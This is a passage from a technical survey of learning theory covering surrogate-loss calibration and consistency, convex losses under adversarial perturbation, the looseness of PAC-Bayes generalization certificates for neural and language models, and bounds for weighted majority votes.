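Cross-entropy has no such threshold, because its minimum is where the classifier's probabilities match the true ones. The hinge also works in a version by Yoonkyung Lee, Yi Lin and Grace Wahba, in which the scores must add up to zero and every wrong label j adds max(0, 1 + s_j) to the loss. For the smudged digit, a three-way tie then gives an average loss of 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.7 = 2.0. Scores of 2 for the 4 and −1 for the others give 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, so the right answer has a lower average loss than the tie.

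*Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (Zhong, 2025) shows that, in general, no useful inequality links the regret of Crammer and Singer's loss to error regret, but one does exist if some available model makes no errors. The paper finds the same problem with another multi-label loss, which adds up a hinge term for each wrong label without constraining the scores. Replacing the hinge with an exponential or a squared hinge fixes the problem, as does keeping the hinge and requiring the scores to sum to zero. All of these losses penalize wrong answers, so a designer can't tell which are safe just by checking that they lie above the 0-1 loss.

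### When the model can't give every input its own score

Calibration is defined for one input at a time. It assumes that the score for each input can be set to its best value without affecting the others, as in a perfectly flexible model. A real model has limited parameters, and changing them to improve one score may worsen another.

A surrogate loss is *consistent* if driving its overall regret to zero also drives the error regret to zero. Calibration and consistency are equivalent when there are two labels and the model can be any function. If the model must come from a limited class, a calibrated loss may not be consistent.

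The simplest example is a classifier with one weight w, which gives an input x the score wx. Suppose that 90% of the inputs are at x = 1 with the label +1, and 10% are at x = 20 with the label −1. Any positive weight gives an error rate of 10%, and any negative weight gives 90%. For small positive weights, the expected hinge loss is

$$0.9(1-w)+0.1(1+20w)=1+1.1w,$$

so it rises as soon as w becomes positive. With negative weights it falls, reaching its minimum of 0.945 at w = −0.05. Minimizing the hinge loss therefore selects a classifier that gets 90% of the inputs wrong, although reversing the sign of the weight would get 90% right.

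The distant inputs cause this, because a small change in the weight moves their scores 20 times as far as the others' and the hinge loss grows with the distance. Switching to the logistic or exponential loss doesn't help. At w = 0, the slope of any loss that passes the 2006 test is φ′(0) × (0.9 − 2.0), which is positive, so the minimum is always at a negative weight. Yet each of these losses is calibrated even for this tiny class of models, because the weight can produce any score at a single input.

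In 2022 Pranjal Awasthi, Anqi Mao, Mehryar Mohri and Yutao Zhong introduced *H-consistency bounds*, which take the limits of the model into account. H stands for the class of available models. As Mohri and Zhong state them, the bounds typically have the form

$$\text{error regret}+M_{0\text{-}1}\;\le\;\Gamma\big(\text{surrogate regret}+M_{\text{sur}}\big),$$

where both regrets are relative to the best model in H, and Γ is an increasing function, such as t or √t. *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses* (2024) stresses that such a bound covers models that only approximately minimize the surrogate, whereas consistency is a statement about the limit.

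The M terms are *minimizability gaps*, one for each loss. A minimizability gap is the lowest average loss that a single model in H can achieve, minus the average that H could achieve if it were allowed a different model for each input. In the one-weight example, a separate weight for each input would bring both losses to zero. The best single weight leaves an error of 0.10 and a hinge loss of 0.945, so these are the two gaps. For the hinge loss Γ(t) is t here, and the bound gives

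$$\text{error regret}\le 0+0.945-0.10=0.845.$$

The actual error regret is 0.80. The bound is valid and nearly exact, but not very reassuring, because a choice with zero surrogate regret can still be terrible.

The result changes if the score includes an adjustable constant. A weight of −2/19 and a constant of 21/19 give inputs at 1 a score of 1 and inputs at 20 a score of −1. Both losses are then zero, so both minimizability gaps vanish, and minimizing the hinge loss finds a perfect classifier. *Enhanced H-Consistency Bounds* (2024) notes the same simplification for any problem in which the gaps are zero, such as when some model in the class solves the problem perfectly.

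Designers usually can't check how large the gaps are. Zhong writes that we "cannot hope to estimate or minimize" the minimizability gap, because it depends on the unknown source of the data as well as on the class of models. But the gap is never larger than the approximation error, which is how far the best model in the class falls short of the best possible function. A large network that can fit almost any pattern should therefore have a smaller gap than a linear model, which helps to explain why cross-entropy works so well for large networks.

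Zhong also proves that the square-root rate holds for a wide range of smooth losses, including those commonly used to train networks with many labels. When the rates are the same, the guarantees differ mainly in their minimizability gaps. The linear bounds of Mohri and Zhong also apply to limited classes if the class can produce every possible score at each input considered separately. The one-weight classifier meets this requirement at both of its inputs, so their new losses are also vulnerable to its distant points.

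An uncalibrated loss can also be the better choice when the model class is limited. Zhong describes 2013 experiments by Philip Long and Rocco Servedio in which some losses that were consistent for the class in use, but not for unrestricted models, did significantly better than a loss that was consistent only for unrestricted models. Choosing by the 2006 test alone would have meant using the worse loss.

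### Why convex losses fail against an attacker

When an attacker can alter the inputs, minimizing a surrogate loss may not minimize the true error, even with two labels and an unlimited model. The *robust 0-1 loss* is the 0-1 loss under the worst allowed change to the input. In *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020) studied this loss for linear classifiers whose weight vector has length 1. Moving an input by a distance γ changes such a classifier's score by at most γ. The robust loss is therefore 1 when the margin is γ or less, and 0 when it is larger.

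Bao and colleagues proved that no convex surrogate is calibrated for this loss. The difficulty arises when an input's two labels are equally likely. If its score is above γ or below −γ, the chance of a robust error is 50%. If the score is closer to zero, the chance is 100%, because whichever label is correct, the attacker can push the input to the other side of the decision boundary. Minimizing the robust error therefore requires a score away from zero, even though neither label is more likely.

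A calibrated surrogate would have to give scores near zero a higher expected loss than scores farther out. No convex loss can do this, because the expected loss at this input is the average of φ(f) and φ(−f), which is never below φ(0) when φ is convex. The expected exponential loss is 1.00 at a score of zero and 1.13 at 0.5 or −0.5, so minimizing it produces the score that is easiest to attack. The expected hinge loss is 1 at every score between −1 and 1, so it doesn't separate the vulnerable scores from the others in that range.

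Bao and colleagues illustrated the effect with two clouds of points in the plane. They flipped the labels of some positive points near the boundary, then found the best linear classifier under the hinge loss and under a shifted ramp loss. The *ramp loss* falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 and is flat on both sides, so it isn't convex. The shift moves the slope towards larger margins. With the hinge loss, 10.4% of the points were within 0.1 of the boundary, where an attacker with that range could push them across, compared with 1.2% with the shifted ramp loss. The ramp classifier was more robust but made more errors on unaltered points.

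Massart's noise condition provides an exception because it keeps the odds of the two labels at least a fixed distance from even at every input. Under this condition, the hinge loss is calibrated for the robust loss, however small that distance is. The logistic loss is calibrated only if the distance is large enough, because its best score, ln(η/(1 − η)), exceeds γ only when the odds are sufficiently uneven. For γ = 0.1, the likelier label must have a probability above about 52.5% at every input.

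The experiments only partly support the theory. On two artificial datasets, the robust regret went to zero with the shifted ramp and sigmoid losses (the *sigmoid loss* is a smooth, S-shaped version of the ramp), but not with the logistic loss. The hinge loss came close to the optimum on one dataset, even though that dataset violates Massart's condition, but failed on the other, where the odds change more gradually near the boundary. Bao and colleagues suspect that a weaker condition than Massart's would be enough for some convex losses.

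They also trained linear classifiers to tell a handwritten 0 from each of the other nine digits, with γ = 0.1 and a shift of 0.5. The sigmoid loss is calibrated at these settings, but its robust error was higher than the hinge loss's for seven of the nine pairs. For example, on 0 and 5 it was 34.0%, compared with 23.3% for the hinge loss. The ramp loss matched or beat the hinge loss for seven pairs. But the condition that Bao and colleagues derive for the ramp loss requires a shift between 0.9 and 1.1 when γ is 0.1, so calibration can't explain its success here. Most handwritten digits have an obvious label, so how a loss behaves when both labels are equally likely may matter less than how well a linear model can fit the clearly labelled digits.

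### Calibrated for the robust loss, but not consistent

The original version of that paper also stated that a calibrated surrogate would be consistent for the robust loss. *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (Awasthi, Frank and colleagues, 2021) gave a counterexample, and Bao and colleagues withdrew the statement in a correction. Awasthi and colleagues also proved that, without assumptions about the data, no continuous surrogate is consistent in this setting. They studied limited classes of models, including linear classifiers and networks with one hidden layer.

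Their positive results need an assumption about the data. A ramp loss is consistent for linear classifiers when some linear classifier achieves the best possible surrogate loss and certain other conditions hold. Bao and colleagues point out that one of these theorems requires that some linear classifier make no robust errors. Some clean benchmark problems meet this condition, but a designer who knew that such a classifier existed would need the guarantee much less.

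Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, removed the limit on the models and obtained a much more favourable answer. Their surrogate takes the worst value of φ over all allowed changes to the input, as adversarial training tries to do. They proved that it is consistent for every source of data exactly when

$$\min_{\alpha}\;\tfrac12\big(\varphi(\alpha)+\varphi(-\alpha)\big)<\varphi(0).$$

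If no minimum exists, the condition applies to the limiting value. The condition means that when both labels are equally likely, some nonzero score must have a lower average loss than a score of zero. Every convex loss fails this condition, for the reason Bao and colleagues found with linear models. Ramp-shaped losses satisfy it if the slope is in the right place, and so does a sigmoid loss shifted towards larger margins.

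This doesn't contradict Awasthi and colleagues, because the models differ. For a linear classifier, taking the worst value over all allowed changes only shifts the loss curve by γ. The curve stays continuous, so their negative result still applies. An unrestricted model can instead move its scores away from zero wherever that lowers the loss.

Frank and Niles-Weed use a small example, adapted from earlier work, to show that convex losses fail. Points of both labels are spread evenly over the same ball, and the attacker can move any point to any other. A classifier that always answers −1 has a robust error of 50%, the lowest possible. A classifier that scores 0.01 at the centre of the ball and −0.01 everywhere else has a robust error of 100%, because the attacker can move positive points away from the centre and negative points onto it.

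The second classifier's exponential loss is e^0.01, or about 1.01, and the lowest possible loss is 1. Its surrogate regret is therefore about 0.01, but its error regret is 0.50. Without an attacker, a surrogate regret of 0.01 would limit the error regret to at most 0.14. Replacing the score of 0.01 with ever smaller scores brings the surrogate regret arbitrarily close to zero, while the error regret stays at 0.50.

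A ramp loss that equals 1 for negative margins and falls to 0 at some positive margin ρ avoids this. Frank and Niles-Weed proved that, for this loss, the robust error regret is never larger than the surrogate regret. This holds because the ramp is an upper bound on the 0-1 loss, and the lowest achievable ramp loss under attack equals the lowest achievable robust error. In the example, the second classifier's ramp loss is 1 and the optimum is 0.5, so the surrogate regret is 0.5, the same as the error regret.

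The ramp's drawback is that it is flat for all negative margins. When every allowed version of an input has a clearly wrong score, the ramp, like the 0-1 loss, gives training no gradient to follow. The theorem guarantees that a near-minimizer is good, but training may not find one. Convex losses have a useful slope at every wrong answer, but minimizing them may not minimize the true error.

### Which data make convex losses safe

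The ball example is extreme, since the attacker can turn any input into any other. Frank (2024), in *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, worked out when convex losses fail on more ordinary data. For data with a smooth enough distribution, a convex loss that passes the 2006 test is consistent under attack exactly when the most robust classifier is unique. Two equally robust classifiers count as the same if every classifier between them is just as robust.

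Suppose that points with the two labels follow bell curves of the same width, centred at −1 and 1 on a line. Frank shows that the most robust classifier is unique if the attacker can move points by less than 1, which is half the distance between the centres. If the attacker can move points by 1, it can make both curves coincide in the middle, so the labels are equally likely at every altered point. Always answering +1 and always answering −1 are then equally robust, and minimizing a convex loss is no longer guaranteed to minimize the error under attack. If the curves instead have the same centre and different widths, the most robust classifier is unique however far the attacker can move points.

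An attack can create even odds between labels that were not in the original data, so clean labels give a designer only limited assurance. Frank's 2025 paper bounds the robust error regret by a constant multiple of the surrogate regret, provided that Massart's condition holds for the data after the best possible attack. The paper also cites an example in which the original data satisfy the condition but the most robust classifier isn't unique. It is still an open question, except in simple cases, which data continue to satisfy the condition under attack.

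In one such case, the data lie in two separate intervals, and the label is +1 with 75% probability in the right interval and 25% in the left. If the attacker's range is at most half the distance between the intervals, the best attack is to leave the points alone. The cap for the exponential loss is then about 20 times the surrogate regret, compared with 7.5 times without an attacker. Frank notes that the extra factor of about 2.6 may be an artefact of the proof. If some classifier makes no robust errors, the cap equals the surrogate regret, as it does without an attacker when the labels are deterministic.

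Zhong's results for limited classes of models are less encouraging. For most classes used in practice, the worst-case versions of convex losses and of the unshifted sigmoid have no useful H-consistency bounds. The worst-case ramp has bounds for linear models and for networks with one hidden layer. Zhong and colleagues also designed smooth losses for adversarial training that do have H-consistency bounds. On three image datasets, networks trained with these losses were more accurate than networks trained with TRADES, then the leading method, on both unaltered and attacked images. The accuracy under attack was measured with actual attacks, so it isn't certified.

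Adversarial training with cross-entropy is much more common than with any of these alternatives, and certified training usually applies cross-entropy to a verified worst case. The negative results already assume that the worst case is known exactly, so a perfect verifier would not fix this problem. The problem comes from the shape of cross-entropy at even odds.

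## How loose PAC-Bayes certificates are

A classifier usually makes more errors on new examples than on the ones it trained on, and a PAC-Bayes bound caps how many more. For neural networks, the cap is often several times the measured test error. Researchers have tightened it a great deal since 2017, mostly by certifying a simpler model than people would want to use, or by fitting the prior to part of the data.

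### The bound and a worked case

Researchers call the distribution Q that supplies the predictor's random parameters the *posterior*, although it need not come from Bayes' rule. Write P for the prior, n for the number of examples in the bound, L̂(Q) for the average error on those examples and L(Q) for the expected error on new examples from the same source. John Langford and Matthias Seeger published the standard version in 2001, and Andreas Maurer sharpened it in 2004. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all posteriors at once,

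$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat L(Q)\,\|\,L(Q)\big)\;\le\;\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{n}.$$

The left side measures how far apart two error rates are:

$$\mathrm{kl}(p\|q)=p\ln\frac pq+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

The left side is zero when the training and true errors are equal, and it grows as the true error rises above the training error. On the right, KL(Q‖P) is the divergence of the posterior Q from the prior P, the average of ln(Q/P) over parameters drawn from Q. It is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. The separate logarithmic term loosens the bound as the required confidence rises.

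Suppose a classifier has a training error of 2% on 60,000 examples and a divergence of 5,000 nats. At 95% confidence, the right side of the inequality is (5,000 + 9.2)/60,000 = 0.0835. The certificate is the largest true error that satisfies the inequality, which is 13.4%. With no divergence, it would be 2.3%. Raising the confidence to 99.9% would add less than a hundredth of a percentage point, so almost all of the gap between the training error and the certificate comes from the divergence.

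A divergence of 5,000 nats is easy to reach. If the prior and posterior are Gaussians with the same standard deviation, the divergence is half the sum of the squared distances the weights have moved, measured in standard deviations. In a network with 500,000 weights, moving each one by 0.14 standard deviations produces about 5,000 nats.

Finding the 13.4% takes a numerical search. Explicit formulas are simpler to train with, but looser. If K is the right side of the inequality, the classic form, L̂ + √(K/2), gives 22.4% in the same case. Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020), in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, trained networks on a form that gives 20.5%. García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, proved that L̂ + K + √(2L̂K) is also a valid bound, and it gives 16.1%.

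### The penalty for leaving the prior

A designer who trains on the classic form of the bound minimizes

$$\hat L(Q)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}},$$

with a version of cross-entropy scaled to lie between 0 and 1 in place of the error. The second term is a penalty for moving away from the prior. In the worked case, cutting the training error from 2% to 1% lowers the exact certificate only if it adds less than about 1,400 nats of divergence. A posterior that errs half as often but lies 1,500 nats farther away would lose to the worse one.

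Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues found that the penalty tends to dominate training, so the posterior often can't move far from the prior. They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST with a prior centred on the random starting weights. The trained network had a certificate of 21.7% and a test error of 5.1%. When they gave the divergence much less weight during training, but still counted it fully in the certificate, the test error fell to 3.1% and the certificate rose to 28.2%. Ordinary training of the same architecture, with no certificate, gave a test error of 0.9%.

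On CIFAR-10, which is harder, the penalty can stop training altogether. With priors chosen without using any data, García-Pérez and colleagues got their best certificate from a network with only 9,946 parameters. It bounded the error at 73.8%, compared with 90% for random guessing among the ten classes. A network with 315,722 parameters reached 75.8%. For still larger networks, training stayed at the prior, a randomly initialized network, so the divergence was zero and the certificate was vacuous.

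The choice of formula can determine whether a network learns anything, even when every formula comes from a valid bound. On a five-layer network with 12,266 parameters, training with either of two explicit formulas stayed stuck at the prior, while following the gradient of the exact bound gave a certificate of 75.6%.

### Priors that have seen data

In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy published the first certificates to attract wide attention. *Escaping Parameter Space* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists Dziugaite and Roy's MNIST result as a certificate of about 17% for a randomized network with a test error of about 2.5%. This was far from tight, but earlier bounds for networks with more parameters than training examples had mostly been vacuous.

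In 2018, Dziugaite and Roy fitted the prior to the training data, with a correction for using the same data twice. Their tightest certificate was 21%, on a network with a 12% test error. A network with a 6% test error had a certificate of 65%.

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues used a simpler method, training an ordinary network on part of the data, centring the prior on that network, and computing the bound on the rest of the data. The posterior then starts from a network that already works, so it doesn't have to move far. On MNIST the certificate fell to 1.55%, with a test error of 1.04%. On CIFAR-10, with 70% of the training data used for the prior, a 15-layer network had a certificate of 16.7% and a test error of 14.8%.

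García-Pérez and colleagues object that, on harder tasks such as CIFAR-10, this amounts to splitting the data into a training set and a test set, with PAC-Bayes as an added complication. The prior is the trained model, and the remaining data are used to test it. (John Shawe-Taylor is an author of both papers.) The published numbers mostly support the objection. In the MNIST example, the posterior was only about 3 nats from the prior, and the prior's network already had a test error of 1.04%. In the CIFAR-10 example, the prior's network had an error of 14.9%, and the final stage lowered it by about 0.15 percentage points.

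Larger gains came with looser certificates. With a nine-layer network and half the data used for the prior, one objective lowered the error from the prior's 25.2% to 23.1%, but its certificate was 37.3%. The objective with the tightest certificate, 29.0%, gave a slightly higher error than the prior.

The case for the method is that it uses all the data for learning and can use the same bound to choose settings without a separate validation set, which helps when labelled data are scarce. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues calculate that even 42 million combinations of settings would add only about 0.0006 to the right side of the inequality. But a tight certificate of this kind does little to explain why the network generalizes, because most of the evidence comes from examples that were not used to build the prior.

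### What recent certificates cover

Standard PAC-Bayes certificates cover a network with random weights, but people normally deploy one with fixed weights. The two can have very different error rates. In the MNIST experiment with a prior chosen without using any data, the randomized network covered by the certificate had an error of 5.1%, while the fixed network at the centre of the posterior had an error of 2.6%.

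Randomness may be another reason certificates are loose. Göring and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the weights of a network trained on CIFAR-10, and its accuracy fell to 67%. Classifying each image by a vote among its nearest training images, using the noisy network's internal features, still gave 84% accuracy, so the final layer was the fragile part. They offer this explanation as an intuition, since some PAC-Bayes bounds are tight despite the randomness.

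Their own method certifies the fixed network without PAC-Bayes. They train five extra networks, each on all but a different fifth of the data. On each extra network's held-out fifth, they measure how often the nearest-neighbour vote is wrong and how often the extra network disagrees with the vote. On further unlabelled images, they measure how often the extra network disagrees with the deployed one. The deployed network can be wrong only when at least one of these three things happens, so its error rate is at most the sum of their probabilities.

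For a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, the three rates on CIFAR-10 were 5.7%, 1.8% and 1.2%. The certificate adds a statistical margin to each and comes to 12.4%. Since the left-out images have labels, one could measure the extra network's errors on them directly. Using the vote instead makes the certificate looser but helps locate the source of the errors.

Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, certify a fixed network's error using a simpler stand-in. The fixed network's error can't exceed the stand-in's error plus the rate at which the two disagree, which can be measured without labels. On CIFAR-10, a PAC-Bayes stand-in had a certificate of 14.0%, but adding its disagreement with the fixed network raised the bound to 28.1%. A compressed stand-in gave 35.1%. The lowest bound, 17.4%, came from training the stand-in on a random subset of the data and testing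 it on the rest, which is in effect a held-out test. A bound based instead on the size of the weights came to about 4 × 10²¹ percent.

For language models, researchers can shrink the divergence by leaving the model unchanged and certifying only a small addition. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, certified prompts that ask Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash whether a comment is hate speech. The prior is the probability a language model assigns to the prompt's text. "Is this hate speech?" had a divergence of only 17.4 nats when the prior model was given the task. With at most 160 labelled examples, the certificate was 46.8% and the test error was 11.2%.

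| Task and model | Test error | Certificate | What the certificate covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 15-layer network (Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues) | 14.8% | 16.7% | Randomized network |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 (Bazinet and colleagues) | 5.8% | 17.4% | Deployed network, through a stand-in trained on a random subset |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 (Bazinet and colleagues) | 5.8% | 28.1% | Deployed network, through a PAC-Bayes stand-in |
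| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 (Göring and colleagues) | 4.3% | 12.4% | Deployed network |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 (Göring and colleagues) | 19.4% | 44.6% | Deployed network |
| ImageNet, DINOv2 features (Göring and colleagues) | 20.9% | 23.1% | Nearest-neighbour vote on a frozen network's features |
| Hate speech, Gemini 2.0 Flash (Madras and colleagues) | 11.2% | 46.8% | One prompt to an unchanged model |

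The newer results hold at different confidence levels, from 90% for the Gemini prompt to 99% for Bazinet and colleagues. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes and ImageNet has 1,000, so a certificate of 44.6% or 23.1% is much stronger on these datasets than it would be with two classes.

Certifying a fine-tuned language model is harder. Bazinet and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to judge whether Amazon reviews were positive. On a loss that cannot exceed 0.18, the model had a loss of 0.010 and a certificate of 0.152. The gap was partly due to the stand-in. Its size counts twice in this version of the bound, once for its own error and once for the disagreement, so minimizing the bound favoured a small stand-in over an accurate one. The selected stand-in had a loss of 0.035. For DistilBERT, a smaller model, the certificate was 0.059.

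In *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) compute a generalization bound for GPT-2 Small and Google's Gemma-2B without changing either model. The bound depends on how many features a sparse autoencoder, a separate network, needs to describe the model's internal activity. It becomes non-vacuous at about 50,000 samples. They concede that an ordinary bound from fresh samples would be tighter, so theirs has little use as a certificate. They defend it as an explanation of why the models generalize.

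### A certificate for reinforcement learning

Developers often improve a language model's reasoning with *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The model answers a prompt, a program checks the answer, and training makes rewarded answers more likely. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, July 2026) presents the first non-vacuous certificates for billion-parameter models trained this way. Zhu, Alur and Kang trained Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, separately on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and turning questions into database queries (text-to-SQL).

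Their certificates are floors on accuracy, which is the same as ceilings on error. Suppose there are m prompts, the model gives k answers to each, and C bits are enough to describe how training changed the model. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every possible change at once,

$$\text{true accuracy}\;\ge\;\text{measured accuracy}-\Big(1+\tfrac{1}{\sqrt k}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2+2\ln C+\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

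The length C takes the place of the divergence. A change that takes C bits to describe has a prior probability of roughly 2⁻ᶜ, so picking that one change gives a divergence of about C ln 2 nats. The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to each possible change and divides the permitted chance of failure among them in proportion to the prior. Changes with short descriptions get larger shares and therefore smaller margins.

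Language models add a difficulty because their answers are random, and the randomness depends on the model. Zhu and colleagues separate the randomness from the model with the standard *Gumbel-max trick*. At each step they add random noise, drawn from a fixed distribution, to the model's score for every possible next token and choose the token with the highest total. The answers have the same probabilities as before, but each one is now a fixed function of the prompt, the noise and the change to the model. Zhu and colleagues can then treat the noise in the proof the same way they treat the prompts. The "1" in the formula covers new prompts, and the 1/√k covers the sampling of answers. With k = 64 answers per prompt, the second term is an eighth of the first.

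An ordinary fine-tuning update is too long for this formula to give a useful certificate. Zhu and colleagues first trained a "teacher" with LoRA, a common method that adjusts a model through small added matrices. They then trained a "student" to imitate the teacher, token by token, on answers the student had generated. The student could change only 3,984 numbers, 16 at each of 249 places in the model. Finally, they rounded each number to one of five values. The resulting update takes between 3,426 and 7,987 bits, less than a kilobyte, and is on average 14,796 times as compressible as the teacher's. Because the penalty grows with the square root of the update's length, the teacher's penalty would be more than a hundred times as large, and its certificate would be vacuous.

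The mathematics student's description is 7,726 bits long, which with 456,285 problems gives a penalty of 8.6 percentage points at 95% confidence. Estimating the measured accuracy from a random 4,096 of those problems adds 2.2 points. The text-to-SQL student has a slightly longer description, but with 2.5 million examples the two penalties total only 6.0 points. Across the four tasks, the certificates are 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the original model's accuracy.

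Compression also makes the model itself worse. The students keep 84–97% of their teachers' accuracy. In mathematics, programming and general knowledge, imitation and rounding lower accuracy by 6 to 11 points, and the bound's allowance for new prompts lowers the certified accuracy by another 7 to 8. In text-to-SQL, these losses total 8 points. Compression causes extra wrong answers, but the allowance only reduces what can be proved, so more data or a better theorem could recover those points without changing the student. A developer who deploys the teacher instead gets the more accurate model but has no certificate for it.

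Skipping the imitation step and training the 3,984 numbers directly by reinforcement learning lowered the certificates by 15 points on average. Starting from a smaller model didn't help. With a two-billion-parameter model and the smallest ordinary LoRA update, the certificates were below the untrained model's accuracy.

The theorem doesn't depend on how anyone found the update, so the teacher's size doesn't loosen the bound. But the prompts must be independent of the prior, which includes the original model. If Qwen's developers had trained it on some of the same public mathematics problems, the theorem would not strictly apply to them. The certificates also cover only prompts from the same source. On the other tasks' prompts, the mathematics student's certificate for general knowledge was 25.9 points above the original model's accuracy, but the text-to-SQL student's certificate for mathematics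 was 4.0 points below it.

Each training stage used 12,800 prompts (200 batches of 64), so the great majority of the prompts in the bound were not used in training. A held-out test on 4,096 of those unused prompts would have had a margin of about 2 points. The study's main contribution is therefore to show that less than a kilobyte can hold most of what this training adds to a model.

### Whether smaller certificates mean better models

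Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues compared certificates with test errors in more than 600 training runs on a tenth of the MNIST training data, varying settings such as the learning rate and the width of the prior. Runs with smaller certificates generally had smaller test errors. All the runs used the same training objective and priors learned from data, so the certificates were close to held-out error rates. On CIFAR-10, certificates also correctly ranked networks of 9, 13 and 15 layers by test error when the objective stayed the same.

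Certificates ranked the networks wrongly when the training objective varied. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained each of the three CIFAR-10 networks with two sizes of prior data and four objectives. In all six combinations of network and prior data size, the four objectives rank in exactly the opposite order by certificate and by test error. For the nine-layer network with half the data used for the prior, the certificates are 29.0%, 30.3%, 37.3% and 86.3%, and the corresponding test errors are 25.4%, 24.5%, 23.1% and 22.0%. Choosing the smallest certificate would have selected the least accurate network every time, with a test error 0.6 to 3.4 points higher than that of the most accurate one.

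The regret inequality explains the reversal. An objective that puts less weight on the divergence lets the posterior move farther from the prior. This lowers the error a little but widens the gap a lot, so the order of the certificates mostly reflects distance from the prior. The effect on MNIST was larger with priors that were not trained on data. The network with a certificate of 21.7% had a test error of 5.1%, while one with a certificate of 36.5% had a test error of 1.5%.

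Other kinds of bounds also have a mixed record. Bazinet and colleagues cite a 2020 comparison of generalization measures by Yiding Jiang and colleagues, in which bounds based on the size of the weights sometimes correlated negatively with performance on new data. In a 2025 position paper, Shuofeng Zhang and Ard Louis argued that many such measures are fragile. But the certificates of Göring and colleagues, who include Zhang and Louis, correctly ranked every architecture the group tested on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Those certificates are based on errors and disagreements measured on unseen images, and include no penalty for distance from a prior.

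With very little data, the penalty can reduce test error. When Madras and colleagues searched for the prompt with the highest training accuracy, they got a long definition of hate speech with a training error of 8.7% and a test error of 14.1%. Searching for the smallest bound gave "Is this hate speech?", which had a higher training error (13.1%) but a lower test error (11.2%). A third prompt had the lowest test error, 10.4%, and a looser certificate of 69.5%. Its prior was a longer text, fitted to prompts that had worked well in an earlier search, and the winning prompt was less probable under that prior.

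## Bounds on average loss that select worse predictors

A group of predictors can be much more accurate than any of its members, because their mistakes can cancel out. A bound that averages the members' losses leaves out this cancellation, so minimizing the bound can replace a good group with its best member. This happens in random forests and Bayesian averaging. In models with hidden variables, even a tighter bound can make training worse. In domain adaptation, which trains a classifier for data unlike its labelled examples, the bound contains a term that nobody can compute, and leaving that term out can ruin the classifier.

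### Weighted majority votes

A *random forest* is a collection of decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of the data. The trees vote on the label of each input. Their votes can count equally, or the designer can choose weights that add up to 1.

For a given input, let Z be the total weight of the members that get it wrong. If the vote is wrong, members with at least half the weight must be wrong, so 2Z is at least 1. The vote's 0-1 loss is therefore never more than 2Z. Averaging over all inputs gives the *first-order bound*,

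$$L(\text{vote})\;\le\;2\,\mathbb{E}[Z]\;=\;2\sum_i \rho_i L_i,$$

where ρ_i is the weight of member i and L_i is its error rate. The vote's error is at most twice the weighted average of its members' errors.

Some votes come close to this limit. Suppose there are two labels and three members. On 30% of the inputs, exactly two members are wrong, with each pair wrong equally often, and on the rest all three are right. Each member then has an error rate of 20%, but the vote's error rate is 30%. With more members, the ratio of the vote's error rate to the members' error rate can approach 2.

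More often the errors partly cancel, and the bound is loose. Suppose three classifiers each err on a different third of the inputs, and a fourth errs on 20% of the inputs. Two of the first three are right on every input, so an equal vote among them never errs. The bound is twice the weighted average of the classifiers' errors. The first three have an average error of 1/3, so their vote has a bound of 0.67. The fourth classifier alone has a bound of 0.40 and a true error of 0.20. No mixture of the four can have a lower average error than the fourth classifier, so minimizing the bound puts all the weight on it, with a regret of 0.20.

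A PAC-Bayes version of the bound uses estimated error rates and adds a penalty for moving away from equal weights, but the penalty is too weak to keep the weight from concentrating on a few trees. With 100 trees, moving all the weight to one tree adds a divergence of only ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. A forest trained on MNIST has about 20,000 left-out examples per tree to estimate the errors, so this adds about 0.0002 to the right side of the PAC-Bayes inequality.

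The *second-order bound* takes shared errors into account. If 2Z is at least 1, so is 4Z², which gives

$$L(\text{vote})\;\le\;4\,\mathbb{E}[Z^2].$$

The average of Z² is the chance that two members, drawn independently according to their weights, are both wrong about the same input. Masegosa, Lorenzen and colleagues call this the *tandem loss* in *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote* (2020). In the example, Z is always 1/3 for the trio, so the bound is 4/9, or 0.44. For the fourth classifier alone, Z is 1 on 20% of the inputs, and the bound is 0.80.

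The second-order bound therefore ranks the trio above the fourth classifier. But the trio's certificate of 0.44 is worse than the 0.40 that the first-order bound gives the fourth classifier, so a designer who computed both bounds and picked the predictor with the smallest certificate would still choose the fourth.

Masegosa and colleagues tested both bounds on forests of 100 trees, using 17 datasets with about 3,000 to 70,000 examples each. Compared with equal weights, weights chosen with the first-order bound raised the test error on every dataset except a mushroom dataset, on which no forest made any errors. The median increase on the other 16 was about 70%. On MNIST the error rose from 3.1% to 16.0%, and on a dataset of printed letters from 3.6% to 15.0%. The average single tree on MNIST had an error of 18.7%, so the reweighted forest had lost most of the benefit of voting. Nearly all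 its weight was on a few of the best trees.

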